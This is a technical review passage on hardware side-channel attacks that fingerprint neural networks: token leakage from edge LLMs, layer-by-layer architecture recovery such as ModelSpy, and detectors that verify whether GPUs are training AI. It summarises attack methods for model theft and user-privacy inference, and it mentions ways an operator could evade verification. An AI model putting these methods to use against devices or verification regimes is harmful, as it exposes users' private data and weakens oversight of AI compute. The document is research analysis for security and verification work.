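One experiment shows the effect of similarity in a side channel. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recorded the electromagnetic emissions of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer, while its processor ran a language model with about a billion parameters, to find out which word the model was producing. They had the model say "hello" followed by one of 50 words related to health and privacy, such as "cancer" and "depression". For each word they collected 2,415 traces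 of the model's last layer, which turns an internal list of 2,048 numbers (the hidden state) into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The classifier, an image-recognition network that received each trace as a picture of its frequencies over time, identified 97.2% of the test traces correctly, compared with 2% for guessing. All 50 words were in the training data, so this is another closed-world score. The conditions were also favourable, with a single device, a fixed processor speed and a hardware signal that marked where to cut each trace.

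The researchers then gave the classifier traces of words it had not learned, and it had to assign each to one of the 50 known words. Its confidence was lower for random English words and words that language models use often than for the known words, but it remained high for medical words. The distribution of confidence values for the medical words overlapped heavily with that for the known words. A confidence cut-off would therefore catch some of the random words but either let many medical words through or reject many known ones.

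Alhalawani and colleagues attribute the overlap to the similarity of the subject matter, and a second attack of theirs supports this. It estimates the hidden state from the trace and uses the model's public weights to rank all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary, so the correct token is always among the candidates. For the unfamiliar word "clinic", the top-ranked candidates included "doctor" and "patient". Related words evidently produce similar hidden states, and the traces preserve some of that similarity. But the attack still needed training examples of a word to identify it reliably. Its best version ranked the correct token among the top 100 for 67% of traces of unfamiliar words, but almost never among the top five. For words in its training data, an earlier version ranked the correct token first 94.3% of the time.

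A wrong answer can still help an attacker if it comes from a similar class. When a classifier confidently picks the wrong medical word, that suggests the user is discussing a medical subject, which Alhalawani and colleagues count as a privacy breach in itself. A verifier that confuses permitted work with prohibited work, for example because prompt-heavy serving looks like training, will make a false accusation or miss a violation.

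An image classifier can make many confident mistakes when unfamiliar classes resemble the ones it was trained on. Chen and colleagues trained one on 100 bird species and tested it on 100 others, using a confidence cut-off to reject unfamiliar birds. It accepted 16.3% of all the unfamiliar images, and 44.2% of those it had given a confidence of at least 0.9. These figures imply that about 37% of the unfamiliar images received a confidence of at least 0.9.

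Improving the classifier may not stop it from giving confident answers about unfamiliar workloads. Vaze and colleagues found that image classifiers with higher closed-world accuracy were generally better at separating familiar from unfamiliar images, as measured by AUROC, with a correlation of 0.95 on standard benchmarks. But when Chen and colleagues gave an aircraft classifier a stronger image-processing network, the share of familiar aircraft it accepted and named correctly rose from 10% to 50%, while the share of high-confidence unfamiliar aircraft it accepted rose from 48% to 87%. These results are compatible because AUROC covers all unfamiliar images and Chen and colleagues' measure covers only those with high confidence, so a classifier can separate the two groups better overall and still be more confident in its remaining mistakes.

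Other measures of uncertainty are also less reliable in these cases. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) describes a method that measures how much a network's answer varies under small changes to its parameters. When unfamiliar inputs closely resemble known classes, their uncertainty values overlap with those of known inputs, which the paper attributes to overlap between the classes themselves.

In the two-feature example, an unfamiliar program could fall at (3.5, 0.5). The classifier would call it training with 99.7% confidence, and a distance check would not reject it, because about 78% of traces of real training runs lie further from the centre. No rule based on these two features could reject the program without also rejecting real training runs at the same point. To tell them apart, the observer would have to measure another feature that differs between them.

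## How far does accuracy fall on networks missing from the training data?

An unseen variant has a correct label among the trained classes, unlike an unknown workload. Patwari and colleagues tested a classifier on unseen variants in 2022, in early work on small devices. On a Jetson Nano, it named the right family for 99% of traces from known networks and 87.2% of traces from unseen variants.

### Eight families on a Jetson Nano

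Each trace in the study records a short program that loads images, loads a network with its weights and classifies the images. Only the network differs between programs. NVIDIA's utility measured memory use, processor load and GPU load about every 1.6 milliseconds. The Nano's processor and GPU share 4 GB of memory, so the memory reading also includes what the network has placed on the GPU.

The main dataset has 3,200 traces, 400 from each family. The researchers used 80% of the traces for training and 20% for the first test. For the second test, they recorded 100 traces from each of five families, using only networks they had left out of training.

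| Family | Networks in training | Unseen variants |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | VGG11, VGG19 | VGG13, VGG16 |
| ResNet | ResNet18, ResNet50, ResNet152 | ResNet34, ResNet101 |
| DenseNet | DenseNet121, DenseNet201 | DenseNet161, DenseNet169 |
| SqueezeNet | SqueezeNet 1.0 | SqueezeNet 1.1 |
| ShuffleNet | ShuffleNetv2 0.5 | ShuffleNetv2 1.0 |
| Inception | InceptionV3 | None |
| MobileNet | MobileNetv2 | None |
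| AlexNet | AlexNet | None |

The two tests cover different sets of families, but this hardly affects the comparison. An error rate of 1% on the 640 known traces is about six mistakes. Even if all six were in the five families that both tests share, accuracy on those families would be about 98.5%.

The small number of networks is a bigger limitation. The 87.2% comes from 500 traces of only eight unseen variants, and 64 of those traces were mislabeled. Mislabeling every trace of a single DenseNet would account for 50 of the errors. The unseen VGGs, ResNets and DenseNets were also fairly easy in one respect, because the classifier had trained on both a shallower and a deeper network from the same family. A ResNet much deeper than any in the training data would have been a harder test.

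### The choice of signal

Patwari and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more powerful boards, the Jetson Xavier NX and the Jetson TX2. They trained a new classifier on each, so the results show that the method works on other boards but don't show that a classifier trained on one board would work on traces from another. With all three signals, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 79.8% on the NX but only from 98.9% to 95.6% on the TX2.

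| Signals | NX, known | NX, unseen | TX2, known | TX2, unseen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All three | 98.5% | 79.8% | 98.9% | 95.6% |
| Memory | 98.6% | 76.8% | 99.7% | 88.8% |
| GPU load | 94.5% | 79.0% | 97.5% | 60.6% |
| Processor load | 83.2% | 65.2% | 90.8% | 89.6% |
| Memory and GPU load | 98.9% | 86.6% | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| Memory and processor load | 98.2% | 77.4% | 97.9% | 94.0% |
| GPU and processor load | 94.7% | 77.2% | 97.1% | 82.0% |

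A signal's accuracy on known networks is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. On the TX2, GPU load is about 7 points more accurate than processor load on known networks but 29 points less accurate on unseen variants. Much of what GPU load captures seems specific to individual networks rather than shared across a family. On the NX, adding GPU load to memory raises accuracy by 0.3 points on known networks and by almost 10 points on unseen variants.

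The best combination of signals for unseen variants differs between boards: memory and processor load on the Nano (89.8% accuracy), memory and GPU load on the NX, and all three signals on the TX2. An attacker could find the best combination only by holding out variants from training, as the researchers did. The 89.8% is slightly inflated because it is the best of seven results on the same test traces.

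### Which families the classifier confused

The mistakes were concentrated in a few families. On the Nano, a classifier that used memory alone mislabelled most DenseNet traces as AlexNet or Inception. DenseNet's memory curve looks like Inception's. Adding processor load corrected many of these mistakes, and most of the remaining ones were DenseNets labelled as Inception. Traces that the classifier labelled as DenseNet usually were DenseNet, but it missed many DenseNet traces.

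On the NX, the classifier mistook DenseNet for ResNet when memory was its only signal, and adding GPU load as a second signal helped. On the TX2 with all three signals, only the ResNet family had poor results. The unseen variants were the same on all three boards, so a new network's resemblance to another family depends on the hardware as well as the network's design.

### Familiar networks under new conditions

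Real devices may run other programs at the same time, so the researchers ran an encryption program alongside the network on the Nano, without retraining the classifier. Accuracy on known networks fell to 86.4% when the program repeatedly encrypted and decrypted 10 MB of data, to 42.6% with 50 MB and to 16.9% with 100 MB. On unseen variants, accuracy with the same three loads was 69.6%, 38.6% and 21.4%. Guessing among eight families would give 12.5%. The 10 MB program lowered accuracy more on unseen variants (about 18 points) than on known networks (about 13).

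Patwari and colleagues consider the 100 MB case unlikely, because such a program would also slow the network down considerably, and they suggest that an attacker could recognise and discard noisy traces. That is reasonable for a small board that does one job. Discarding traces works less well for a verifier, because an operator could avoid scrutiny by keeping a second program running.

Chaudhuri and colleagues found that running a background program on a data-centre GPU had almost no effect on their classifier's accuracy. It identified a language model's family 89.25% of the time while matrix multiplications ran in parallel, about as often as without them. However, if the training data included traces recorded with the multiplications running, this result doesn't show how accurate the classifier would be with an unfamiliar background program.

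Accuracy also fell substantially when the networks' task changed. Patwari and colleagues gave the networks a new final layer with 10 outputs instead of 1,000, and fed them much smaller images. The original classifier then scored 71.7% on known networks and 82.4% on unseen variants. It scored lower on known networks because it never recognised AlexNet, which has no unseen variant. InceptionV3 cannot process such small images, so the test on known networks covered seven families. If each had the same number of traces, accuracy on the six other than AlexNet was about 84%, a fall of about 15 points from the original task. That is slightly more than the 12 points lost on unseen variants in the original test.

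The researchers also trained and tested a classifier on networks built in TensorFlow. Its accuracy was 99.1% on known networks and 94.0% on unseen variants. This smaller fall is hard to interpret because the test covered only four families and the paper lists DenseNet201 among both the training networks and the unseen ones.

### Networks from a new family

Every unseen variant in these tests belonged to one of the eight families, so the study did not test networks from a ninth. Accuracy on those networks could only be zero, but an experiment could still show which wrong names the classifier gives and how confident it is in them. Patwari and colleagues leave open-world classification to future work.

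The overall accuracy therefore depends on the mix of networks a classifier meets. If *a* is its accuracy on known networks, *b* its accuracy on unseen variants, *v* the share of traces from unseen variants and *u* the share from new families, overall accuracy is

*a*(1 − *v* − *u*) + *bv*

Suppose half the traces come from known networks, 30% from unseen variants and 20% from new families. If accuracy is 99% on known networks and 87.2% on variants, as on the Nano, and every trace from a new family is misclassified, overall accuracy is 75.7%. The new families account for 20 of the 24.3 percentage points lost.

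### A later test with eleven unseen models

In *Architectural Whispers*, Nazari, Fang and colleagues (2024) held out variants on larger machines. Their attack measures power indirectly. When a processor exceeds its power limit, it lowers its clock speed, which slows every program running on it. The attacker repeatedly times six small programs of its own to infer how much power the neural network is drawing. An attacker with administrator rights can lower the power limit to trigger the slowdown, while an ordinary user has to add load until the processor reaches the normal limit.

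The researchers trained the classifier on 20 models in eight families, including the transformer families ViT (images) and BERT (text), then tested it on 11 other models from the same families.

| Machine | Attacker's rights | Exact model, known | Family, known | Family, unseen |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Intel Xeon W-2135 | Administrator | 99% | 100% | 92% |
| Intel Xeon W-2135 | Ordinary user | 90% | 93% | 86% |
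| Intel Xeon E5-2650 v2 | Administrator | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| Intel Xeon E5-2650 v2 | Ordinary user | 84% | 91% | 84% |
| AMD EPYC 7302 with RTX 3070 GPU | Administrator | 88% | 90% | 89% |
| AMD EPYC 7302 with RTX 3070 GPU | Ordinary user | 77% | 83% | 81% |

Family accuracy fell by 7 or 8 points on the Intel machines and by 1 or 2 on the AMD machine, compared with 12 on the Nano and 19 on the NX. But judging by their names, four of the 11 unseen models (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-large, DistilBERT and BERT-base) have the same designs as models in the training data, with different weights. If the classifier recognised those four as well as it did the known models, its accuracy on the other seven was about 87% in the best case, not 92%. The fall would then be about 13 points, close to the Nano's.

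Nazari and colleagues give results by family for the AMD machine, and these also need careful interpretation. ConvNeXt had the lowest accuracy, at 79%, but its only unseen model was one of those copies, so a new design can't explain the errors. MiT had the highest accuracy, but it was the only family that performed image segmentation (dividing a picture into labelled regions), so the classifier may have recognised the task. The classifier also confused ViT with BERT, which the researchers attribute to both being transformers.

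Nazari and colleagues did not hold out a whole family either. In their 5G test, Shuvo and colleagues treated unseen variants as inputs to reject, so the test gives no comparable figure. Some researchers have held out language models when testing detectors of training workloads, but those detectors use labels broader than network families. Others try to avoid using a list of designs by recovering a network layer by layer.

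### Why broad labels hold up better

If Patwari and colleagues had used their classifier to identify the exact network instead of its family, it would have misidentified all eight unseen variants, because none of them was among its labels.

A broader label also raises accuracy on known networks, because confusing two closely related networks no longer counts as an error. In the test by Nazari and colleagues, accuracy on known models was 1 to 7 points higher for the family than for the exact model. *Open DNN Box by Power Side-Channel Attack* (2019) reports a larger difference. Its classifier identified a network's architecture from power measurements 96.5% of the time, and 95.17% of the time after the researchers added fine-tuned versions of each network. When it also had to distinguish versions by how many of their weights were zero, accuracy dropped to 75.88%.

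The tests by Anwar and colleagues across two GPUs show how much this forgiveness is worth when the networks are familiar but the hardware is not. If *e* is the accuracy for the exact network and *w* the share of wrong answers that stay within the right family, accuracy for the family is

*e* + (1 − *e*)*w*

When the researchers trained a random forest on the Quadro and tested it on the Tesla, it identified the exact network 42.5% of the time and the right family 81.4% of the time, so about 68% of its wrong answers were in the right family. In the other direction, it scored 45.3% and 59.7%, and 26% of its wrong answers were in the right family. Both shares exceed the roughly 10% expected if the mistakes were random among the 56 image networks. Although the two tests had similar accuracy for the exact network, their accuracy for the family differed by more than 20 points.

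Networks in the same family tend to have the same kinds of layers, connected in similar ways, but differ in the number and size of those layers. A classifier can identify the family of a new network if the trace reflects these similarities more strongly than the differences. Patwari and colleagues rescale each trace, which removes much of the difference in overall size, but size still matters. With windows of only 1.5 seconds, their classifier confused three families of small networks (MobileNet, SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet) with one another, and sometimes with ResNet, perhaps because the ResNets included the small ResNet18.

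Chaudhuri and colleagues group image transformers into families by the company that released them rather than by design. Google's ViT-base and Meta's DeiT-base have the same number of layers and attention heads, the same internal width and the same input size, but the classifier has to put them in different families. It identified the company with 84.75% accuracy, while separate classifiers that were given the company identified the number of attention heads every time. A new model with the same dimensions from a third company would produce a similar trace, and its design would not indicate the right label.

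Even a label based on a network's design can be too broad for the signal. Shuvo and colleagues use only three such labels, and their classifier recognised 99.4% of windows from recurrent networks but 87.1% of those from convolutional ones. Most of its errors were between convolutional networks and transformers, which can exchange similar amounts of data during training. Merging those two classes would remove most of the errors, but the observer could no longer tell which of the two a device was training.

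## Does reading a network layer by layer remove the need to have seen it?

Besides using broad labels, fingerprinting software can cope with new networks by identifying their layers instead of naming the whole network. It labels each moment of the trace with the type of layer the chip is computing, estimates that layer's settings (such as the size of its filters) and joins the layers into a complete design. Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), calculate that just five layer types allow about 10<sup>70</sup> different networks of 100 layers. Nobody could record all of those, but a few hundred networks can supply many examples of each layer type.

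Reading layer by layer does recover networks that nobody recorded beforehand, but it still depends on a list of known layer types, settings, software libraries and chips. In tests, accuracy dropped sharply when the library or chip was not on that list.

In their survey, Horváth and colleagues also distinguish studies that recover a network's components from studies that rank known candidates. Of the 12 studies they list that target only the architecture, seven recover components and five rank candidates.

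### Two earlier systems

Maia and colleagues read networks layer by layer on desktop GPUs by training a neural network to give every sample of the magnetic signal one of 12 labels, such as convolution, ReLU or pooling (which shrinks an image by merging neighbouring values). This labeller reads the signal forwards and backwards, because the layers on either side of a sample help identify it. Other networks then estimate each layer's settings separately, and a final calculation adjusts the estimates until every layer's output fits the next layer's input. The researchers trained the system on 500 networks and tested it on 64 others. On an NVIDIA Titan V, it labelled 96.8% of samples correctly and recovered the exact sequence of layers for 40 of the 64 networks.

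*DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to ordinary processors. It used a built-in energy counter that gives 1,000 readings a second, compared with 47,000 from Maia and colleagues' sensor. The system was trained on 10,000 networks and labelled 99.26% of readings correctly in tests on 1,152 others.

### The ModelSpy evaluation

Xiao and colleagues' system, ModelSpy, picks up a GPU's radio emissions with an antenna, placed one metre away in most tests. To evaluate it, they generated 2,820 network designs with between 2 and 152 layers. Some are variants of AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and BERT, made by randomly adding, removing or changing layers. Others are random convolutional, recurrent, transformer or linear networks.

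The researchers picked 2,560 designs at random for training and tested on the other 260. For 2,300 of the training designs, they recorded only the GPU's memory traffic, which a profiling tool can log together with the correct layer labels. Memory traffic rises and falls much as the emissions do, so the labeller could learn from it first and then adapt to real emissions from the remaining 260 training designs.

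The researchers repeated the experiment on five consumer GPUs from NVIDIA's RTX 30 and 40 series, training and testing on the same GPU each time. On average, ModelSpy correctly labelled 97.6% of time steps, each 0.1 milliseconds long, and got 94.0% of the layer settings right. Its accuracy on settings was lower for linear layers (84.2%) and for LSTMs (78.3%), which are recurrent layers made up of many brief operations.

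For comparison, the researchers retrained Maia and colleagues' method on the same emissions, and it labelled 87.1% of time steps correctly. Maia and colleagues designed it for clean signals from a sensor within millimetres of the power cable, and it had no memory recordings to learn from. ModelSpy scored 92.5% without those recordings, so about half of its lead over their method comes from training on them.

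### Why 97.6% of time steps is not 97.6% of networks

All three studies use normalised edit distance to compare the recovered sequence of layers with the true one. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the recovered sequence, divided by the number of layers in the true network. Suppose the true sequence is convolution, normalisation, ReLU, pooling, convolution, normalisation, ReLU, linear. If the system misses only the second normalisation, the correction takes one insertion, so the distance is 1/8, or 0.125.

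ModelSpy's average distance was 0.14, or about one correction for every seven layers. The earlier method's was 0.49, or about one for every two. ModelSpy did best on variants of AlexNet (0.046) and worst on ResNet-101 (0.20). ResNet-101 has about 340 operations, including normalisations, activations and additions, so a distance of 0.20 amounts to nearly 70 corrections.

The share of correct samples looks much better than this because it gives long layers more weight. In Maia and colleagues' test, convolutions accounted for 75% of the samples, and the system recognised 99.6% of those. Activation functions such as ReLU made up 32% of the operations but only 9% of the samples. The system recognised little more than half of the samples for two of them, sigmoid and tanh. Mislabelling a brief activation hardly changes the share of correct samples, but it makes the sequence wrong.

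The position of the errors also affects whether the recovered sequence of layers is correct. An average ModelSpy trace lasts 0.12 seconds, or 1,200 time steps, so at 97.6% accuracy about 29 steps are wrong. If all 29 are at the edge of one long convolution, the sequence is still correct, but a single wrong step in the middle splits that convolution into two with a false layer between them, which takes two deletions to correct. Software can remove some of these splits, but it may also remove real short layers.

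The two measures are only loosely related in Gao and colleagues' results. They trained several versions of their labeller, and Maia and colleagues' method, on the same 500 networks. Sequence similarity in the table is 100% minus the normalised edit distance.

| Labeller | Correct time steps | Sequence similarity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maia and colleagues' method | 89.88% | 54.45% |
| Only the part that recognises shapes in the trace | 96.57% | 58.16% |
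| Without the part that tracks the order of events | 98.32% | 78.19% |
| Without the training penalty for errors on whole layers | 98.03% | 83.58% |
| Complete | 99.01% | 96.23% |

Both versions have an accuracy of 98% per time step, but the one with slightly more correct time steps has a sequence similarity of 78%, compared with 84% for the other.

An average distance also doesn't show how many networks were recovered exactly. Maia and colleagues' average was 0.118, but 40 of their 64 networks had a distance of zero, so the other 24 averaged about 0.31. Xiao and colleagues give no count of exact matches. The settings have to be right as well. If each setting were recovered with 94% accuracy and errors were independent, all the settings in a network with 20 of them would be right only 29% of the time.

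Even a perfect sequence of layers can leave part of a network's design unknown. In a ResNet, some connections skip over layers, and an addition joins them to the main path. Maia and colleagues can detect the addition but can't trace which earlier layer supplies its second input, so they assume that each layer feeds only the next.

An approximate design may be enough for a thief. Xiao and colleagues rebuilt four networks from their traces and trained them to classify small images, and each came within one percentage point of its original's accuracy. This is only weak evidence that the designs match, because different designs can reach similar accuracy on such a task. When Maia and colleagues ran a similar test, their rebuilt AlexNet scored 85%, more than the original's 82%.

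### Parts missing from the list

Xiao and colleagues state that ModelSpy can identify new architectures as long as their layer types and settings occur in the training data. They give even-width filters as an example of a setting that would be difficult for it to identify. Like a classifier of whole networks, the labeller assigns one of its known labels to anything those labels don't cover.

The earlier systems build some of these limits into their rules. Maia and colleagues require filter widths to be odd, so their system can't return a width of 2. Gao and colleagues allow widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and they round the number of filters in a layer to a power of two, so a layer with 96 filters would be reported as having 128. They also assume that every filter reads all of its layer's input channels, which isn't true of some layers that MobileNet and EfficientNet rely on.

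A small gap in the list can affect many networks. If each layer independently had a 1% chance of being an unlisted kind, only about 60% of 50-layer networks would contain only listed kinds. Real layers are not independent, since a design that uses an unusual layer once tends to use it throughout. More networks would be fully covered than this figure suggests, but the system would fail badly on the rest.

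Programs other than inference pose a bigger problem. All three studies recorded only neural networks performing forward passes. The labeller would still produce a sequence of layers if it were given a trace of a weather simulation. Maia and colleagues' final calculation would then adjust the settings until the layers fitted together, because it is designed to always return a valid network. A large adjustment might indicate that the trace doesn't come from a network, but they use this step only to repair estimates.

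### New networks from the same generator

The 260 test networks were new to ModelSpy, but the researchers drew them at random from the same generated collection as the training networks. A ResNet variant in the test set therefore probably differs from some training networks by only a few added or removed layers. Gao and colleagues also split a single generated collection, and Maia and colleagues produced their random training and test networks in the same way.

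The labellers use neighbouring layers as clues. If normalisation nearly always follows convolution in the training networks, a labeller can use that pattern to recognise a brief normalisation in a noisy trace. The same pattern could lead to errors on a network that follows a different order. Maia and colleagues also correct the labels by rule, treating pooling before an activation function as an error. Some networks do have this order, and the rule would replace correct labels for them with wrong ones.

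A stricter test would leave every ResNet out of training but keep convolutions, normalisations and additions from other networks, to show whether familiar parts remain recognisable in an unfamiliar arrangement. The closest test in these studies is a small experiment by Maia and colleagues on four little-known networks that they had downloaded and not used in training. They measured how often adversarial inputs crafted on the rebuilt networks fooled the originals, and the success rates were close to those they got with the exact designs. They did not report edit distances for these four networks.

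### New software

Strictly speaking, a labeller recognises the operations that a chip performs to compute a layer, and these depend on the software. Xiao and colleagues note that a library can compute the same convolution with any of several algorithms, each of which leaves a different trace. They tested the effect on an RTX 3060 Ti with 100 unseen networks:

| Training library | Layer labels, PyTorch | Layer labels, TensorFlow | Settings, PyTorch | Settings, TensorFlow |
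|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PyTorch | 97.1% | 66.9% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| TensorFlow | 82.8% | 94.8% | 68.3% | 91.0% |
| Both | 97.5% | 95.0% | 93.6% | 91.5% |

ModelSpy's share of correct labels fell by 30 points when it was trained on PyTorch and tested on TensorFlow, even though it had seen every layer type in training. Whole-network classifiers failed in a similar way when Anwar and colleagues switched libraries, so reading a network layer by layer doesn't solve this problem.

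Xiao and colleagues address this by training on both libraries, which raises accuracy on TensorFlow to 95.0%, about the same as training on TensorFlow alone. This is a good remedy for a thief, because only a few libraries are in wide use and the memory recordings are easy to automate. But the test then no longer includes an unfamiliar library, so the result shows that a single labeller can learn two libraries, but not whether learning two prepares it for a third. None of the three studies trained on two libraries and tested on another.

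There are also more software variants than libraries. Maia and colleagues warn that an upgrade can change the signal, and they kept all software versions constant. Some optimisation tools merge two layers into one operation, which creates a new kind of part. Xiao and colleagues handle this by again extending the list, adding a label for each merged pair, such as "convolution + ReLU", and report little loss of accuracy. A verifier would find it harder to keep such a list complete, since large AI developers often write their own low-level code.

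### New chips

Xiao and colleagues also trained ModelSpy on each of the five GPUs and tested it on the other four. The averages below follow from their results for each pair:

| Training and test GPU | Layer labels | Settings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same GPU | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| Different GPUs, both RTX 30 series | 91.6% | 84.1% |
| Different GPUs, both RTX 40 series | 85.5% | 79.6% |
| GPUs from different series | 70.5% | 67.7% |

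The researchers conclude that the method can work even if the training and test GPUs differ. That is reasonable within a series but doubtful between the two series. They report no edit distances for these tests. On a processor it had not trained on, Gao and colleagues' system labelled 79.79% of time steps correctly, but its sequence similarity was only 59.83%, so at 70.5% the recovered sequence would probably be even worse.

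Training on several graphics cards helps if one of them resembles the target. Maia and colleagues left out one of six cards at a time and trained on the other five. They got 61.3% of labels right on the oldest card, a GTX 960, but 87% to 94% on three versions of the GTX 1080, where the training data still included the other two versions.

Adapting to a new chip can also take relatively few recordings. Gao and colleagues built their system from recordings of 10,000 networks on the old processor, then retrained it with recordings of 100 networks on the new one. Sequence similarity rose from 59.83% to 97.55%. This is an advantage over whole-network classifiers, which need recordings of every network they are supposed to name. But the observer has to know which chip to prepare for and have access to one like it.

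### Making the references afterwards

In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) object to training in advance, arguing that systems trained this way fail on any combination of layer settings missing from the training data. They add that estimating one layer requires accounting for the settings of earlier layers, so the number of combinations to prepare for grows with each layer.

The first claim is too strong for settings that a system estimates as a number instead of choosing from a fixed list. Gao and colleagues, for example, estimate how much calculation a layer performs and work out the number of filters from that, which could in principle give a number absent from the training data. They then lose this advantage by rounding to powers of two. The objection holds for settings that a system chooses from a fixed list, such as filter width.

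Kurian and colleagues instead produce reference traces during the analysis, one layer at a time, and compare them with the recording. They report 99.91% accuracy on Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for running neural networks, in tests on networks including MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50. The method needs more computation for each network it analyses, and the observer must know the target's software and be able to run other networks on the same device.

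With this method, the list covers the layer types and settings that the observer thinks to try, instead of depending on what researchers recorded beforehand. The Edge TPU's own software limits which layer types and settings can run, but a GPU has no comparable limit because anyone can write a new operation for it.

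## How do detectors of training handle unfamiliar workloads?

Proposals for verifying AI agreements often depend on determining whether a chip is training a model at all, which is a coarser question than which network it is running. Every program either trains a model or doesn't, so a detector of training always has a correct answer available, unlike a classifier limited to eight network families when the chip runs a ninth. The detector can still get an unfamiliar program wrong, either by flagging a simulation as training or by missing a new form of training.

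Gargiulo and Kulp report 97% accuracy on language models that were not in their detector's training data, and Rahman and Tajdari report 98% across nine types of GPU. In November 2026, Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector and tested them on new recordings, and one labelled every window of ordinary prefill as training.

### Seventeen language models on one H200

In a study published in September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp recorded traces of 17 open language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, on a single H200 GPU. Each model ran inference and three forms of training: full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights; low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights; and gradient accumulation, which processes several batches before each weight update. The dataset has ten five-second traces for each combination of model and task, 680 in total, plus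 250 traces from 25 non-AI workloads, one of which is the idle GPU.

For a given model, inference and training used the same text length of 512 tokens and, with few exceptions, the same batch size, so the detector couldn't tell them apart by the amount of data in each pass.

For the main test, the researchers divided the data into five parts, keeping each model's traces in the same part, and tested the detector on each part after training it on the other four. Accuracy averaged 97% over repeated divisions. The macro F1 score, the unweighted mean of the three classes' F1 scores, was 0.955. A detector that labeled every trace "training" would have an accuracy of 55%, because training accounts for 510 of the 930 traces.

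Each test used models the detector hadn't seen, but it had often trained on their close relatives. The 17 models include Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and a random split will usually leave at least one of these in the training data when another is in the test. Kimpson describes the 97% as accuracy on unseen model families, which overstates the result. All 17 models are also text transformers, and 13 of them ran with a batch size of 8. The test doesn't show whether the detector would recognise the training of an image network.

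Gargiulo and Kulp's evaluation shows even less about unfamiliar non-AI work. They grouped the data by model and report no test that leaves out a whole kind of non-AI program. Putting all the data from each of the 25 workloads in either the training set or the test set would not have been enough, because several workloads are near-duplicates. Four are matrix multiplications that differ in number format or shape, and two are Fourier transforms. If the 16-bit multiplication were in the test set, the 8-bit one could still be in the training set.

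Apart from the idle GPU, the non-AI workloads are single operations repeated in a loop, such as sorting, copying memory or generating random numbers. Some, including convolution and layer normalisation, are also building blocks of neural networks. None is a complete program, such as a video renderer or a weather simulation, which would combine many operations.

### The dip during a weight update

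The lack of complete programs matters because training stands out most by how its signal changes between the phases of a training step. The GPU's current is fairly steady during the forward and backward passes. During the optimizer update, which is limited by memory bandwidth, the signal becomes quieter and its power shifts towards low frequencies. The phases differ most below 200 Hz, and almost all the signal's power lies below 20 kHz, which helps explain why the detector hardly needs its fast digitiser. Its accuracy was still 94.6% when the researchers kept only one sample in 256.

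They also wrote a separate rule that looks for this dip directly in traces the forest has labelled as inference. It measures the signal's strength over time and calculates

dip depth = 1 − (lowest average strength over 20 milliseconds) / (median strength)

If the strength falls to a third of its usual value during the update, the depth is 0.67. Steady passes give a depth near zero. An idle pause also produces a deep dip, so the rule also requires more than half of the power during the dip to lie below 10 kHz. Idle pauses usually fail this condition because most of their power is high-frequency noise.

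Gargiulo and Kulp set the depth threshold at the lowest value for which the rule relabelled none of their inference or non-AI recordings, so the absence of extra false alarms on those recordings is a result of the calibration. It is weak evidence about other programs, because few of the 25 non-AI workloads closely imitate the dip that the rule relies on. A single operation repeated in a loop is unlikely to alternate between heavy calculation and heavy memory traffic, but a simulation that calculates the forces on millions of particles and then rewrites their positions in memory does alternate, and it could produce a similar dip.

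### Nine counters and about 160 workloads

In a June 2026 study, Rahman and Tajdari cover a much wider range of workloads. Their 1,404 runs consist of 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other programs. The inference runs include language models, image classification, speech recognition and image generation. The other programs include scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering and video processing.

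The classifier takes one reading a second, which is too slow to show details of a training step, such as a brief dip in power. It therefore uses 166 features of each window. Of these, 117 are summary statistics of the nine counters, such as average power and highest memory use. The rest describe patterns over time, such as whether power rises and falls regularly and how quickly memory use levels off.

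With 30-second windows, accuracy on the pooled data from all nine GPU types was 98.2%. The classifier recognised 98.9% of training windows and mistook 3.1% of the others for training. The researchers kept all the windows from a run on the same side of the train-test split, but did not keep all the runs of a workload together. Workloads had about nine runs each on average, so most probably appeared in both the classifier's training data and its test data. The 98.2% therefore probably measures accuracy mainly on new runs of familiar workloads.

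In a stricter test, Rahman and Tajdari left one workload at a time out of the detector's training data, and accuracy on undisguised runs averaged 97.6%. They report 100% accuracy on undisguised runs of familiar workloads when the training data include the same GPU type. The drop in accuracy on an unfamiliar workload is therefore better estimated as 2.4 points than as the 0.6-point difference from the pooled score, which also includes 421 runs of deliberately disguised training.

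An average of 97.6% can also hide complete failure on individual workloads. If the study's roughly 90 undisguised workloads count equally, a classifier that always got two of them wrong and the rest right would average 97.8%. A verifier would want to know which two, since a cloud customer might run one of them every day.

When one workload is held out for testing, similar ones remain in the training data. Three-quarters of the inference runs are of language models, including Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, so a classifier tested on one of these has already learned from several others like it. The researchers list some kinds of work they did not record, including data-processing pipelines and predictive analytics. They also list servers that handle many users at once, which are among the most common workloads in AI data centres.

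### From one GPU type to another

Rahman and Tajdari also tested how well the classifier copes with unfamiliar hardware:

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight GPU types | The ninth type | 100% for eight of the nine types, at least 99.4% for the B200 |
| One data-centre type | Another data-centre type | Above 90% |
| One consumer type | A data-centre type | Often below 50% |

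The results in the first row are better than those other researchers got when they moved network classifiers between GPUs, where some classifiers lost 20 points or more. Detecting whether a GPU is training a network transfers more easily than identifying the network. The variety of the detector's training data also helps. For eight of the nine GPU types, that data included at least one other GPU of the same generation. The exception was the RTX 4050, a laptop GPU, where accuracy was also 100%. A classifier trained only on the laptop's own recordings scored 95.1%, so many recordings from other GPUs were apparently more useful than a few from the laptop itself.

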